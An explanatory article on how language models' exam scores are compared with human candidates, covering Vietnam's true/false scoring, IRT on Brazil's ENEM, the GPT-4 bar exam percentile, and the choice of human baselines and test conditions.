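Vietnam's education ministry issued Decision 764 on 8 March 2024, as Le reported in *The Ministry of Education and Training of Vietnam to issue the structure*. The decision set the format of the graduation exam from 2025 onwards, with each paper worth 10 points. In History, candidates answer 24 four-option items worth 0.25 points each and four true/false items worth up to one point each. In Mathematics, they answer 12 four-option items, four true/false items and six short-answer items.

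A true/false item has four statements, and the candidate judges each one separately. The mark depends on how many of the four judgements are correct:

| Correct statements | Official mark | Proportional credit | Difference | Chance with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 4/16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 6/16 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1/16 |

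Someone who flips a coin for every statement scores an average of (4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00)/16 = 4.90/16, or about 0.306 points per item. With proportional credit, the average would be 0.50. Blind guessing earns an average of 2.725 points on a whole History paper but only 1.975 in Mathematics, because guessing a short answer earns almost nothing.

According to the newspaper Công Thương, the format was chosen because candidates need thorough knowledge to get full marks, and a random guesser gets them one time in 16, compared with one in four on a four-option item.

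Under this rule, the mark depends on how the correct judgements are spread over the items. On the 2026 Biology paper, the model Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of the 16 statements correctly (3, 2, 3 and 3 on the four items) and earned 1.75 points. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a fixed answer of "true, true, false, false" to every item, regardless of its content. This also got 11 statements right, but the split was 2, 4, 1 and 4, which earned 2.35 points.

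The fixed answer scored higher than coin flips on 18 of 20 exams because true and false statements are not evenly spread over the four positions. In Mathematics, the first statement was true in every item of the published keys. A model's score on the true/false items is therefore evidence of knowledge only if it beats both this fixed answer and the 0.306 points per item expected from coin flips.

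### Eight models on Vietnam's scale

THPT-Ladder, the benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues published in August 2026, has 632 items from 21 official exams in 11 subjects, held in 2025 and 2026. Eight models answered the items one at a time in Vietnamese, with any figures included:

| Model | Share of all marks | Statements judged correctly | Points per true/false item | Loss against proportional credit |
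|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.8% | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 92.0% | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.7% | 89.6% | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9% | 84.2% | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.3% | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

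Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B but earned slightly fewer points per item, because its mistakes were spread over more items. If each of Qwen's judgements had independently had a 92.6% chance of being right, it would have judged all four statements correctly on about 74% of the items and earned 0.860 points per item. Its mistakes were more concentrated than that, so it got all four right on 81% of the items and earned 0.884 points per item.

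Nguyen and colleagues used the ministry's published distributions to turn marks into ranks. Under the official scoring rule, Qwen3.5-27B outscored 77% of the 481,293 candidates who sat History in 2025. With proportional credit for its true/false answers, it would have been at the 90th percentile. The difference of 13 percentage points is about 63,000 candidates.

The paper's abstract links this fall to a loss of 0.042 points, but that is Qwen's average loss per true/false item across all the exams. Four such losses would total 0.17 points, which is impossible on a single History exam because each imperfect item loses either 0.15 or 0.25 points. The fall of 13 places suggests that the loss in History was larger.

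The 90th percentile compares Qwen's mark under proportional credit with candidates' marks under the stricter official rule. Proportional credit would have raised many candidates' marks too, so this is not the rank Qwen would have had if everyone had been marked that way. The 13-place difference is the error from marking the model by one rule and the candidates by another. Recalculating the ranks would require the candidates' answers to individual statements, but the published distribution contains only total marks.

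### Ties and coarse marks

Nguyen and colleagues count only the candidates who scored lower than the model, not those who tied with it, so their percentiles are lower bounds. Qwen3.5-27B got full marks in Mathematics in 2025, but its percentile was 99.95. The maximum score is 10, so the remaining 0.05% of the 1,126,172 candidates, roughly 560 people, must also have got full marks.

A model's percentile rank is higher if the researcher counts candidates with the same score as well as those below it. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 candidates score below 7.25, 60 score exactly 7.25 and 240 score higher. A model that scores 7.25 is at the 70th percentile if the researcher counts only the candidates below it, the 73rd if the count includes half of the ties, and the 76th if it includes all of them.

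Ties are common because the mark scale is coarse. Most marks differ by multiples of 0.25 points, and near the middle of the distribution a difference of 0.25 can move a candidate several percentiles. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the benchmark cannot distinguish between two models whose marks are within 0.25 points of each other.

The best models also score near the top of the scale. On the 18 exams with a complete ten-point paper in the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.67 and GPT-5.5 9.64. Each got full marks on eight, so those eight papers cannot show which is better. Weaker models' marks can vary more, and their ranks change a great deal between subjects. InternVL3.5-8B was at the 18th percentile on one exam and the 98th on another, so its average mark is a poor guide to its rank on any particular paper.

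### Are the same exams hard for people and models?

Qwen3.5-27B scored 10 out of 10 in Mathematics 2025, the exam with the lowest candidate average (4.78). It ranked lowest in History 2025, even though candidates averaged higher there, at 6.52.

Nguyen and colleagues ranked the 18 exams by the candidates' average mark and by each model's mark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Among the open-weight models, InternVL3.5-8B had the highest correlation, at 0.35, followed by the larger Qwen model at 0.04 and the smaller at 0.02. The five closed models had correlations between −0.14 and 0.22. None of these correlations differs significantly from zero.

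With 18 exams, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Nguyen and colleagues argue that 18 exams are enough, because the rankings for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 correlate at 0.86 on them. But that only shows that 18 exams are enough to detect a very strong relationship. The best models also get full marks on many papers, so their results vary little.

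A cohort's average mark depends on who sits the subject as well as on how hard the exam is. Still, the results rule out a close match between the exams that are hard for people and those that are hard for models. A model's perfect score on a Mathematics paper is therefore no reason to expect another perfect score on a paper that candidates find easier.

### How IRT turns answers into a mark

ENEM has no partial credit on its multiple-choice items, but two candidates with the same number of correct answers can still get different marks. Inep uses a three-parameter IRT model, which gives the probability that a person of ability θ answers an item correctly:

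P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Ability, θ, is usually measured in standard deviations from the average of a reference population, so θ = 1 is one standard deviation above average. The parameter *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability around *b*. The parameter *c* is the chance that someone with very low ability answers correctly, mostly by guessing.

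Take an invented item with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2. For a person of average ability, θ = 0:

P(0) = 0.2 + 0.8/(1 + exp(2)) = 0.2 + 0.8/8.39 ≈ 0.30

For a person two standard deviations above average, θ = 2:

P(2) = 0.2 + 0.8/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.2 + 0.8/1.135 ≈ 0.90

At θ = *b*, the probability is halfway between *c* and 1, which is 0.60 here. It would be 0.50 only if candidates had no chance of guessing correctly.

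Some test designers multiply *a* by 1.7 inside the exponent, for historical reasons. With that version and the same *a*, the average person's chance would be 23% instead of 30%. A researcher who uses an authority's parameters has to use the version of the formula that produced them.

To estimate someone's ability, the designer looks for values of θ that make the whole pattern of answers likely. Suppose a test has the item above and an easy one with the same *a* and *c* but *b* = −1. One person gets only the easy item right, and another gets only the hard one right. The probabilities of these patterns are:

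| Pattern | At θ = 0 | At θ = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy right, hard wrong | 0.637 | 0.095 | 6.7 |
| Easy wrong, hard right | 0.0282 | 0.0018 | 15.7 |

Both people have one correct answer, but missing the easy item and getting the hard one right is stronger evidence of low ability than the reverse. An able person would almost never miss the easy item, so the correct answer to the hard one was probably a lucky guess.

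Inep estimates a candidate's ability as a weighted average of 40 ability levels, giving more weight to levels that fit the candidate's answers well and are common in a population with a bell-shaped distribution of ability. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average and gives even a perfect answer sheet a finite mark. Reyes reports that ENEM marks have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so an ability estimate of θ = 1 corresponds to about 600.

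For most candidates, the share correct is still a good guide to the mark. Reyes found that it explained 88% of the variation in marks, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings. The unexplained 12% corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.35 standard deviations (√0.12), enough to matter near a university's cut-off. Ranking a model by its share correct is therefore reasonable but approximate when the authority has not published item parameters.

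### Scoring models with ENEM's own parameters

In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto (2025) applied Inep's published item parameters to ten language models' answers to the 2022 and 2023 exams. They also fitted a model that estimates ability in all four sections together, but this changed section scores by at most 0.12 standard deviations.

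They conclude that similar accuracies can hide ability gaps of more than one standard deviation. Their main example is GPT-4o, which got 74.9% of all items right, and DeepSeek-R1, which got 75.4%. Under the official parameters, GPT-4o's ability in Mathematics is −0.30 and DeepSeek-R1's is 1.71. But GPT-4o got 13 of 44 Mathematics items right and DeepSeek-R1 got 30, so the gap is visible in the section scores without IRT.

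Three models with almost the same Mathematics score are a better illustration:

| Model | Correct Mathematics items | Ability (θ) | Approximate mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 44 | −0.52 | 448 |
| GPT-4o | 13 of 44 | −0.30 | 470 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12 of 44 | 0.92 | 592 |

Llama 4 Scout had the fewest correct answers but by far the highest ability estimate. This can happen if its correct answers were mostly on the easier items while the other two models missed easy items and got harder ones right. But blind guessing gets about nine of the 44 items right, so all three models were only a few items above chance. A few lucky answers can change the estimate a lot in this range, so the gap of 1.2 standard deviations may be a poor guide to how the models would do on another exam.

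Taschetto and Fileto also compared the models with 665,421 candidates who had the same booklets. The candidates got 39.8% right on average, and the top quarter began at 47.8%. OpenAI's o3 got 94.4% right, which put it in the top 1%.

How a researcher runs a model also affects its rank. DeepSeek-R1 got 82% of the Humanities items right in this study, whereas Bender and colleagues measured more than 98% on the 2023 and 2024 editions. Differences in prompts or settings may have lowered its score more than any choice of scoring formula.

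### PATCH and the eighth-grade mathematics test

The choice of formula can also affect whether a model's lead over people is statistically significant. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025) gave four models 88 mathematics items from TIMSS 2011, an international study of school pupils. They compared the models with eighth-grade pupils in 56 countries and regions, each typically represented by a random sample of about 4,000.

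TIMSS publishes its item parameters, so Fang and colleagues could score the models on the pupils' scale. They used the three-parameter formula for multiple-choice items and related formulas for open questions, some of which allow partial credit. Because the models are sensitive to wording, the researchers repeated the test with 11 versions of the instructions and combined the results.

GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, ranked first under both scoring methods. Its lead over South Korea, the best-performing country, was statistically significant when scored by share of correct answers (p < 0.01) but not when scored by IRT (p = 0.24). Hungary fell from 11th place to 16th when the scoring changed, while most other ranks changed little.

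Fang and colleagues take the IRT result as a rejection of superhuman performance. That is too strong, because GPT-4V had the highest estimate, and a lead that isn't significant may still be real. Even a significant lead would not have shown superhuman ability, because the comparison was with the average Korean pupil, and many pupils score above their country's average.

The confidence intervals for the models are probably too narrow, because the 11 versions of the instructions were all tested on the same 88 items. Combining their results reduces the uncertainty from wording but not from the choice of items.

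### Why millions of candidates don't make the rank precise

A model that answers 90% of 45 items correctly has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1/45) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points, if the items are a random sample of those the exam could have contained. A rough 95% interval extends nine points either side. To reduce the standard error to one point, the researcher would need 900 items. Adding candidates makes the human distribution more precise but leaves this figure unchanged.

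The standard error of a model's score can have a large effect on its rank. A model that answers 16 of 45 Mathematics items correctly has a standard error of about 3.2 items. Among the ENEM 2023 candidates whom Moraes and colleagues counted, scores within one standard error of 16 run from about the median to the 75th percentile. The range is this wide even though the human figures come from more than two million people.

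The Vietnamese format adds to the problem because four true/false items carry 40% of the marks. A model that judges three of an item's four statements correctly loses half a point, as much as it would lose for two wrong answers on four-option questions.

Perfect scores need a different calculation, since the formula gives a standard error of zero when every answer is right. A model with a true error rate of 6.4% would still get all of 45 randomly chosen items right one time in 20.

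Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated queries to a fixed model may reduce the noise in its answers but do not create new respondents. In their account, the precision of an ability estimate depends on how many items the model answers, while the precision of an item's parameters depends on how many different respondents there are. ENEM's parameters are precise by this standard because so many people sit the exam, whereas a benchmark calibrated on a few dozen models has much less data for estimating them.

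A researcher has to account for the sampling error when claiming how a model would rank on next year's exam or in the subject as a whole, because its rank could differ on other papers. If the claim is only about where the model would have ranked on one particular paper, the researcher has to account only for the model's variation between runs.

### Does an item work alike for people and models?

A rank by official marks requires no theory of how the model answers. If its answers would have earned 8.5 in History, it beats every candidate with a lower mark. To read θ as a measure of the same ability in people and models, a researcher has to assume more. A model and a person with the same θ must have the same chance of getting each item right:

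P(correct | θ, model) = P(correct | θ, person)

Exam authorities rely on this invariance when they compare groups of candidates. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* against interpreting a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait without first testing that assumption. Test designers choose and calibrate items on people, so an item that separates strong pupils from weak ones may not separate strong models from weak ones. Fang and colleagues accept that using such tests on models is debatable, but consider them better than benchmarks that have not been validated on any population.

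The assumption fails if a mathematics item is harder for English learners than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics (an example adapted from *Psychometric Alignment*, 2024). Psychometricians call this differential item functioning and can test for it whenever they have both groups' answers.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied such a test to people and chatbots. They used a 22-item school chemistry test, which 931 students had answered, and a 40-item section of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 respondents. Six chatbots answered each test 20 times. For each item, they fitted the equation

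log[P/(1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

where P is the chance of a correct answer, R is the respondent's score on all the other items, and G is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, people and chatbots with equal scores elsewhere have the same chance on this item. A non-zero β₂ means that one group has an advantage, and a non-zero β₃ means that the advantage changes with ability.

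By this method, 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam items worked differently for the two groups. To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. They found no false alarms on the entrance exam and few in chemistry, where three items gave false alarms in more than 10% of the runs. One of those three was among the 10 chemistry items that had seemed to work differently.

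However, the check does not account for the tendency of 20 runs of one chatbot to repeat the same mistakes, whereas each random sample consisted of separate people. The study had, in effect, six chatbot respondents rather than 120. The results are good evidence that these six chatbots differed from students on many items, but weaker evidence about chatbots in general.

Researchers can also test whether a respondent's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible for a person. On five items ordered from easiest to hardest, someone with three correct answers would ideally have the first three right. If they instead got the first, third and fourth right, they missed the easier item and got the harder one in two pairs of items. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, calculated this count and three related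 measures for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tests. All three chatbots' patterns were significantly more irregular than people's on every measure.

These models are from 2024, and stronger ones make fewer mistakes in which a pattern could appear. But if a model's pattern is this irregular, the three-parameter formula will treat some of its correct answers to hard items as lucky guesses and give it a lower mark than its percentage of correct answers would suggest.

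### Comparing item by item

Researchers can also use the answer record to compare the model with the cohort on each item. The simplest method subtracts the item's facility from the model's result. On an item that 90% of people got right, a correct answer puts the model 10 points ahead of the cohort, and a wrong one puts it 90 points behind. These differences average to the model's lead in mean accuracy, so researchers can trace the lead to particular items.

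In the chemistry test, the students' average was 71% and the chatbots' was 76%. The differences on single items were much larger:

| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Chatbots' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48% | 98% | +50 points |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | +49 points |
| 8 | 97% | 99% | +2 points |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | −42 points |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | −44 points |

The chatbots' and humans' scores on each of the 22 items differed by an average of 26 points, five times the difference between their overall averages. The chatbots did better on 14 items and worse on eight.

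Plain subtraction doesn't separate the model's general ability from its behaviour on the item, since a strong candidate beats the cohort's average on nearly every item. With IRT parameters, the researcher can compare the model with people of the same estimated ability. Someone with θ = 2 has a 90% chance of answering the invented hard item correctly and a 99.8% chance on the easy one. If a model with that estimate misses the easy item, the result would be very unusual for a person of that ability, so the item is worth examining.

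The researcher should make this comparison for one model at a time. Zeinfeld and colleagues pooled older and newer chatbots, whose total scores formed two clusters. A pooled figure such as 48% on item 6 could mean that each chatbot was right about half the time, or that some nearly always got the item right and others nearly always missed it.

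## Which people, under which conditions, does the baseline describe?

Claims that a model "beats humans" are usually about a wider population than an exam's cohort, such as all school leavers, all lawyers or all adults. If a share *s* of that population sat the exam, then

population mean = *s* × (mean of those who sat it) + (1 − *s*) × (mean the others would have had)

Suppose that 60% of a country's school leavers sit an exam and average 50%, and that the other 40% would have averaged 30%. The mean for all school leavers would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42%, so a model that scores 46% is below the exam takers' average but above the average for all school leavers. In practice, nobody knows how the other 40% would have scored, so without further information the mean for all school leavers could be anything from 30%, if they would have got every item wrong, to 70%, if they would have got every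 item right. A larger cohort does not narrow this range if it is still 60% of its population.

### Who sits ENEM?

A Gazeta do Acre's *enem 2024 quase 10 mil inscritos tem mais de 60 anos* (2024) broke down registrations for the 2024 ENEM by schooling. About 1.8 million people had already finished secondary school, 1.6 million were in their final year, and 841,546 (19.4%) were in the two years below. Another 24,723 had not finished school and were not attending it. Women made up 61% of the total, and nearly 10,000 people were over 60.

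A baseline that covers all of these people averages the scores of candidates with very different preparation. Pupils in the lower years have not yet studied the whole syllabus, which lowers the average. Those who left school earlier may have forgotten part of it or spent another year preparing. Researchers have narrowed the group in different ways. Reyes studied high-school students, while Moraes and colleagues counted candidates who were finishing school.

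Many people who register never sit the exam. Itabira Online put attendance at about 70% in 2025. O Dia (2026) reported that in 2026, 32% missed the first Sunday and 36% the second, the highest rate since the pandemic. The Mathematics baseline for 2026 will therefore cover about 6% fewer people than the Languages baseline. If those who dropped out between the two days would have scored ten points below the rest, their absence raises the second day's average by only about 0.6 points.

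Changes in how people enrol could matter more. In 2025 the government filled in registrations for 1.9 million final-year pupils at public schools, and 1.34 million of them confirmed, according to Itabira Online's *Minas Gerais foi o segundo estado no ranking* (2025). In 2026 enrolment was automatic, and the government blamed this for the higher absence, as Emerenciano reported. Yet attendance among final-year public-school pupils rose from 53.8% to 65%, according to Tribuna de Minas' *Enem 2026 tem aumento na participação de alunos da rede pública* (2026). Absence and attendance can both have risen if the 65% is a share of all such pupils, not just of those who registered.

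The extra pupils include some who would not have signed up themselves, and they are probably less prepared on average. The cohort's mean score could then fall in 2026 even if no pupil knew less than before, and a model of unchanged ability would appear to improve relative to people.

### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

The choice of comparison group had a large effect on one of the best-known claims about a language model. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Many US states use this exam to license lawyers. It is scored out of 400, with half of the marks from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written tasks. GPT-4's reported score was 298, and the most common pass mark is 270.

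In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report did not explain its calculation. The closest match he found was a chart for the February 2019 sitting of a similar exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. In February 2023, 62% of first-timers passed, compared with 35% of repeaters.

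Martínez ranked the same GPT-4 scores against other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The pass mark of 270 is at the 31st percentile of first-timers, so 69% of them pass. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-timers, including the 31% who failed, so it beat (62 − 31)/69 = 45% of those who passed. The paper's abstract gives 48%, but in its conversion chart the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, two points above GPT-4's.

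The figures for February and July come from published charts, but Martínez had to model the first-timers. The model assumes a bell-shaped distribution centred on the national first-timers' mean of 287.6. Martínez estimated its standard deviation, about 35 points, from the pass rate in a single state, New York. If the true figure were 30 or 40, GPT-4's rank among first-timers would barely change, moving to the 64th or 60th percentile respectively. Its rank among those who passed is less certain, since it would move to the 49th or 41st percentile.

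Martínez argued that first-time test takers are the most accurate comparison, or those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, according to NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The objection to the February figure is sound, because few readers of "the top 10% of test takers" would have imagined that most of those test takers had failed before.

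Comparing GPT-4 only with people who passed probably understates its rank slightly. Some borderline candidates passed through good luck, while others who failed through bad luck are excluded, so the average of those who passed would be a little lower if they sat another version of the exam. They also don't represent practising lawyers, who might do worse on a general exam years after preparing for it.

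### What exam conditions do to human scores

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on the distinction between performance, someone's result on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. The way a researcher or examiner runs a test can lower people's performance without changing their competence. This matters for a claim about whether the model or the people know more, but not for a claim about which would get the higher mark in the exam.

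Time limits usually favour the model, because researchers seldom impose one that lowers its score. Recruited people can be under more time pressure than exam candidates. Declerck and colleagues note that SQuAD, a reading test, advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. A later version asked for a minute per question. Neither figure shows how many correct answers people lost by hurrying, and measuring that would require a trial that gives extra time to some people at random. For ENEM, the best evidence is the position effect that Reyes measured, which combines fatigue with lack of time and favours a model that receives each item separately.

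Low effort by pupils also favours the model, because it lowers the human baseline. NAEP and PISA results have no consequences for the pupils who take part, so some may not try. If 10% of pupils mark four-option items at random and the others get 70% right, the average falls to 65.5%, a loss of 4.5 points. Computer-based tests can detect some of this low effort by recording answers given too fast for the pupil to have read the question.

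Even in high-stakes exams, not every candidate has a reason to aim for the highest possible mark. Martínez points out that lawyers gain little from scoring far above the bar exam's pass mark, which makes a high percentile there less impressive than on a competitive test. Brazil's education ministry pays an extra R$200 to students in a dropout-prevention programme if they sit ENEM in their final year, so some of them may take it for the money rather than for a university place.

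Blanks lower human scores slightly when a wrong answer costs nothing, as in ENEM. If 2% of candidates leave a five-option item blank, random guesses would have added 0.4 points to its facility. A model that has to choose an option picks up those points. The effect can be much larger if an exam deducts marks for wrong answers. With five options and a deduction of a quarter of a mark, blind guessing gains nothing on average:

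1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0

On an exam with five options per question and a quarter-mark deduction for each wrong answer, someone who can rule out two options gains an average of 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a mark by guessing, but a cautious candidate may leave the question blank. If a researcher then compares plain percentages of correct answers, the model benefits from guesses that the rules discouraged people from making. To avoid this, the researcher can tell the model about the deduction, let it leave questions blank, and score both the model and the people by the official marking rules.

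School leavers have just studied the syllabus, while an adult who left school 20 years ago may remember little trigonometry. A model that only equals the ENEM cohort in Mathematics would therefore probably outscore most adults. Comparing final-year pupils with the many candidates who finished school in earlier years gives a rough measure of forgetting, but the gap would also reflect selection, because people who come back for the exam are not typical of their old classmates.

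### How often do researchers report the conditions?

Exam authorities publish their rules, but benchmark makers who recruit people often don't report comparable details. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those did not state how many people took part. One report mentioned a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the reports.

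They also measured how much such details matter. They took 960 items from ten of these benchmarks, cut each down to two answer options, and varied how long people saw the image and whether they knew the question beforehand. The 100 people who took part online got these results:

| Time to view the image | Question first shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
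| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

Thirteen of 20 models outscored people in the hardest condition, but only six did in the easiest. The difference between conditions reached 24 points on one benchmark.

These losses should not be applied to ENEM, because no school exam shows a picture for only 80 milliseconds. Even the easiest condition understated what people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, they got 60.6% right, whereas the published human score is 98.95%. The published score comes from the full benchmark in its original format, but much of the gap is probably due to the display, because people could not zoom in. If an author used 60.6% as "human performance", the comparison with models would partly reflect the limits of the display.

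### What conditions does the model get?

The prompt alone can change a model's rank a great deal. Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with a bare request to answer them, and it got 70.9% right. With a description of the exam, a template and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The longer prompt seems fairer, because candidates also know what exam they are sitting and have practised on sample questions.

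As with ENEM, describing images in words can help or hurt a model's score, and leaving out the questions that need images probably raises it. Keeping those questions but withholding the images lowers the score severely. When Kang and colleagues did this, their models got between 49% and 60% right on questions where guessing gives 50%.

A comparison favours the model if it can use tools that the exam candidates did not have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and external tools. It also recommends testing each system with its built-in tools, though it acknowledges that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. These recommendations conflict when a system has built-in web search and the human baseline comes from candidates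 who sat the exam without it. A researcher could switch the search off or recruit people who may use it too, but the exam candidates cannot serve as the baseline for the system with search.

Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively took the bar exam "open-book", since its training distilled a huge amount of text into its parameters, but this seems too strong. A model without search can't look up a passage, and its recall can be wrong, as a candidate's can. It was trained on far more text than any candidate has read, which helps explain its high score but doesn't breach the exam's conditions.

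Repeated attempts can raise a model's score without any gain in knowledge. A model that is right 60% of the time on an item has a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴) of being right at least once in four independent attempts. Counting that as a success is unfair to candidates, who submit one answer, because picking out the right attempt requires the answer key. Taking the most common of several answers does not require the key and could be part of how a system works. Martínez ran each setting five times and averaged the results, which reduces noise without inflating the score.

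The condition that worries researchers most is contamination, which means that the exam's questions, and perhaps the answers, were in the model's training data. Past ENEM papers and official answers are on the internet. Suppose that a model has memorised a share *m* of the items and would get a share *a* of the rest right. Its score is

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

Contamination always raises the score, but it adds little for a model that would have done well anyway. With *a* = 0.85 and *m* = 0.2, the score is 0.88 instead of 0.85. The same formula gives a rough test of whether contamination could explain a model's lead. OpenAI's o3 scored at least 94% in ENEM Mathematics, where the average candidate gets about a third right. If o3 were no better than that candidate on unseen items, it would need to have memorised (0.94 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 91%, of the exam. Contamination could more easily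 explain a lead of two or three points between models.

A researcher can measure contamination by comparing a model's results on exams from before and after its training data ends. The share of people who answered each item correctly helps to check whether the later exam was harder, but only roughly, because the items that people find hard are not always hard for models. The comparison also needs many items. For a model that gets about 90% right, the difference between two papers of 180 items has a standard error of 3.2 points, so comparing one pair of ENEM papers could miss an effect of several points. Burnell and colleagues would avoid contamination by keeping test items private. That protects new tests, but published exam items stay uncontaminated only until the next models train on them.

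### Can language models estimate a score for the whole world?

Some researchers want to replace narrow human baselines, not just describe them better. The classical way to adjust a sample is post-stratification, which weights each group's measured result by its share of the population. If 20% of adults are university graduates and score 80% on an item, 50% have only secondary schooling and score 60%, and the other 30% score 30%, the estimate for all adults is 16 + 30 + 9 = 55%. The method fails for groups that nobody tested.

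Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use language models to estimate how people worldwide would do on a question, starting from the results of a narrower group. One of their examples is a PISA question about walking speed, which 19% of the tested 15-year-olds answered correctly. They give a language model the question, the 19% figure and a description of the pupils, and ask what percentage of randomly chosen people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors. They convert the resulting probability *p* to a difficulty level, L = −log_B(*p*). With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

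Nobody has given these items to a random sample of humanity, so there is no direct way to check the estimates. Romero and colleagues instead tested the method on a smaller task. They gave five language models the results of one subgroup, such as older participants or a single country, and asked them to predict the results of the full sample:

| Test | Mean error of the five models | Mean error of using the subgroup's result unchanged |
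|---|---|---|
| ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

The language models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, two of them were slightly better than no adjustment and three were worse. Their predictions also correlated less closely with the differences between TIMSS items (0.53 to 0.71) than the unadjusted results did (0.83). The models' correlation was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States and England, but close to zero in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

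The ICAR errors measure how far the model's predictions were from the scores of ICAR samples, not from the world's score. Each sample included the subgroup, which made it easier to predict. Estimating the world's score would mean extrapolating much further, since the largest ICAR samples had a mean age of about 25 and roughly three-quarters of the people in one of them lived in the United States.

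The published tables also suggest that language models disagree about how far the world's results would differ from the tested sample's. On ICAR, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the sample's results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. If the two models judged essentially the same items, their estimates must have been at least 17 points apart on average, so at least one of them would be a poor guide to how the world would do.

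One objection is that the method is circular, because it measures humans on a scale defined by human results. Romero and colleagues reply that people could choose the average human foot as a unit of length and then use it to measure both feet and other objects. This is a good answer to that objection, but it does not address a separate one, that language models help to set the human figure with which researchers then compare them.

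If language models tend to underestimate people on the kinds of question that models answer well, the human baseline will be too low on those questions. Romero and colleagues are right that others can evaluate the extrapolations, but testing them within existing samples might not expose this error. A better check would be to fix the estimates for a population that has never taken the items, and then test a random sample of that population.

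The choice of population is also debatable. Romero and colleagues note that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so its average may be easier for AI to reach than that of healthy, educated people. A model that beat the world average on a school exam might still score below nearly every student who took it.

### A representative sample, or the people who sat the exam?

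Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the baseline. They chose adults because many abilities that matter in practice don't fully develop until adulthood, and required schooling because education usually sharpens those abilities. Each AI system would get a percentile in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and attention.

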